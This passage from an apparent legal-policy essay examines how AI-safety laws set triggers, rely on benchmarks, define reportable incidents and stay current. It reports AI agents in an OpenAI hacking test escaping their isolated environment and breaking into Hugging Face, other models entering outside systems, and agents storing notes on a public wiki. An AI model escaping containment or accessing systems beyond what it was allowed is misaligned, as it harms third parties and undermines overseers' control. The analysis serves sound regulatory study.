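A third kind of trigger compares each model with other models. The AI Act does this in principle, since it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Such a trigger keeps up with the frontier without amendment, but it also stops covering old models that are still dangerous. Suppose a law covers every model within 10 points of the highest score on some index. A model that scores 80 is covered when the highest score is 85 but not when it reaches 110, although the model is just as useful to a terrorist as before.

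The right trigger therefore depends on the harm. A relative trigger suits loss of control, where the worry is abilities that no earlier model had. A fixed trigger is better for help with a pathogen, which is dangerous at the same level of ability however far the frontier moves. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

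A law could name the dangerous ability, but testers usually can't confirm an ability until training has finished. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a law would give developers a reason not to look for the ability. It seems safest to apply the obligation when a model meets any one of several triggers. The EU comes close to this, since the Commission can designate further models by criteria such as their number of users or access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). But the AI Office has to notice a model before the Commission can designate it.

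### Tests that reach their ceiling

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act names a particular test, and three well-known measures show why that was wise. Each tracks an ability that a legislator might have wanted to follow, though none is a safety test.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the set saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). If a 2025 law had required an outside audit of any model scoring above 50%, it would still apply to Astra, but the score could no longer show how much stronger the next model was. Epoch had also replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, so a court would have to decide which set the law referred to.

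METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. If a law required government approval for any model that reached 40 hours, neither the regulator nor a careful developer could prove whether a model had reached that limit. Whether the law applied would effectively depend on who had the burden of proof.

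In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often got wrong in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved all the other problems in the set would score about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A law with a limit of 90% would therefore have caught mainly models that had memorised the answers. The state would also have had to rely on an audit by OpenAI, a developer to which the test applied.

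A test that has reached its ceiling still has some use. If a model can't answer even easy questions about growing a virus, it probably can't help much with a weapon, so a low score is still good evidence of safety, although a high score doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. A statute could allow for this by using the named test as a first filter and requiring other evidence from developers whose models score above, say, 80%. Its requirements would then become stricter as models improved, without an amendment.

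### The break-in at Hugging Face

Even a good trigger and a good test won't help if an obligation's text doesn't describe what goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently looking for information that would help them in the test. Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

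This is close to what legislators had in mind when they wrote about loss of control. But SB 53 requires a developer to report only four kinds of critical safety incident, and the break-in doesn't clearly match any of them.

| Incident under SB 53 | The break-in |
|---|---|
| Theft of a frontier model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | The right kind of event, but nothing near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
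| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the last row is of much use to a regulator. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. It is less clear that leaving a test environment through a software flaw counts as deception, so lawyers could easily disagree about whether OpenAI had to report anything to California.

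The injury requirement was added late, through amendments that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Companies therefore don't have to report trivial events, but they also don't have to tell the state about an escaped agent until someone is hurt. The act is inconsistent on this point, since AGORA's copy shows that the whistleblower chapter also counts a theft of weights that causes only property damage, while the reporting chapter does not.

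The AI Act's definition is broader. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm also notes that industry has widely criticized many of these terms as vague. The break-in might count as a breach of fundamental rights obligations if the agents reached personal data, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that the next one may not have to be reported.

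Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) restates the four outcomes, but it is guidance on high-risk systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty. Under the EU's Code of Practice, they should report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

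Two other incidents involving OpenAI show how uncertain the reporting duty is. Between May and early July, more than 3,000 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made 14,666 edits to a German wiki for software developers, where they stored results and left tips for later agents. A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). But OpenAI filed no formal report after another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), which adds that the law leaves unclear how severe an incident has to be. A drafter in 2024 would probably not have listed the takeover of a wiki among the harms to prevent.

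The AI Act may not apply to the Hugging Face test. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that experts doubt the Act covers these incidents, while a Commission official thinks it can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the public learned of them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found these voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. By mid-October, the Office had not found a breach.

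### What a general duty would have required

A duty of reasonable care would have applied to the test from the start, because it isn't limited to a list of incidents or to models already on sale. The developer would have had to act as a sensible developer would when asking powerful agents to find and exploit flaws in software.

Such a developer would expect the agents to look for ways out of their test environment. OpenAI could reply that no one had known about the flaw the agents used. That is a fair answer to a complaint about the escape, although a court might still ask why a single flaw was enough to let them reach the internet.

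This defense is much weaker against a complaint about monitoring. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13, but OpenAI did not discover its agents' probable role until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. A claimant could argue that reasonable care included watching the agents during the test and being able to stop them within minutes. No court has ruled on this, and OpenAI might show that such monitoring was harder than it seems.

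The general duty would have done less for everyone else. It wouldn't have told OpenAI which authority to inform, or by when. If the agents had escaped and done no damage, nobody could have sued for negligence, and the public might never have heard of the escape. Reporting therefore needs a specific rule, and a better one would cover any unauthorised access to an outside system by a developer's agents, whether or not someone was hurt.

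### Devices for renewal

One way to keep an obligation current is to require the "state of the art", meaning the best methods available at the time. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers commit to a state-of-the-art safety framework, and often need state-of-the-art safeguards unless a less advanced method conclusively rules out the risk. This demands more than industry custom, which Judge Hand refused to treat as a complete defence in *The T.J. Hooper*. If one developer finds a better way to contain agents, the others have to match it. But developers know the most about what is possible, and one that keeps its best method secret doesn't raise the standard for anyone. The best available method may also be inadequate against loss of control.

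Legislators can also let a regulator change the numbers. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the computing threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission decides when that is, and the threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026. It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall, because two possible aims require opposite changes. To keep singling out the most advanced models, as its published answers describe, the Commission would have to raise the threshold as developers use more computation. To keep covering a fixed danger, such as help with a pathogen, it would have to lower the threshold as training a model with that capability takes less computation.

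California considered a similar power. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025). The final act only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027. This leaves the decision with elected politicians, who can ignore the advice. The recommendations cover only three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The act does not tell the department to review what counts as a critical safety incident, so the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed could remain after every yearly review.

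SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, which is a long gap when capabilities change quickly. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the length of task an AI system can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would increase eightfold between annual reviews. The EU Code also allows at most 12 months between reviews, but requires an earlier assessment if a developer has reason to think its framework has become inadequate. Its examples include a near miss involving another company's similar model. The July break-in should therefore have prompted every signatory with comparable agents to reassess its framework, though each signatory judges for itself whether it has sufficient reason. A review can also weaken a framework, as when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

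An expiry date forces the legislature to act because the law otherwise lapses, which gives an advantage to whoever would prefer no law. In July 2023 the US Congress failed to renew a programme that protected high-risk chemical plants against terrorism, and federal inspectors lost their power to enforce it even though the danger remained. An expiry date is safer when it applies only to a named test or threshold, while a general duty stays in force.

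British safety law has a similar structure. The Health and Safety at Work Act sets a permanent duty, and the regulator can approve and replace codes of practice with the government's consent. If a prosecuted company has not followed a relevant code, the court treats the breach as proved unless the company shows that it met the duty another way. The EU's AI Act also combines a fixed duty with a replaceable code, but developers need not sign the Code, and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code also appeared two months after the deadline the Act set for it. If the Act doesn't apply to tests before release, revising the Code can't make it apply.

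### Whether general duties update themselves

People who favour general duties often say that these duties never go out of date, which is true of their wording. The same duty of "reasonable care" that covered runaway barges in 1944 now covers runaway AI agents. A developer doesn't need to wait for a ruling before it responds to a new danger, because it knows a court may later judge what it did.

But someone still has to work out what the words now require. The developer does so first, and has an interest in an interpretation that costs little to follow. Courts do so last, and the cases against Wyndham, SeaWorld and LabMD took between four and ten years. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it falls 81-fold in four years. A court ruling on the July break-in in 2030 would explain what care a developer should have taken with the agents of 2026, but the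 agents of 2030 may need quite different precautions.

Reed and colleagues similarly argue that checking a company's conduct afterwards becomes an ineffective way to manage risk when AI systems act on their own, and that regulators need to move from reacting to taking an active part.

For a general duty, an active regulator would publish dated notices stating what the duty currently requires. After the July break-in, it might have announced within a month that reasonable care in any test of hacking ability includes live monitoring and a second barrier to the internet. A developer that followed the notice would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, and each notice would lapse after a year unless the regulator renewed it. Kaplow's analysis suggests that such short-lived rules are rarely worth the effort of writing unless they apply often or each revision takes little work. The regulator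 would also need people who understand the newest agents well enough to write a notice within a month.
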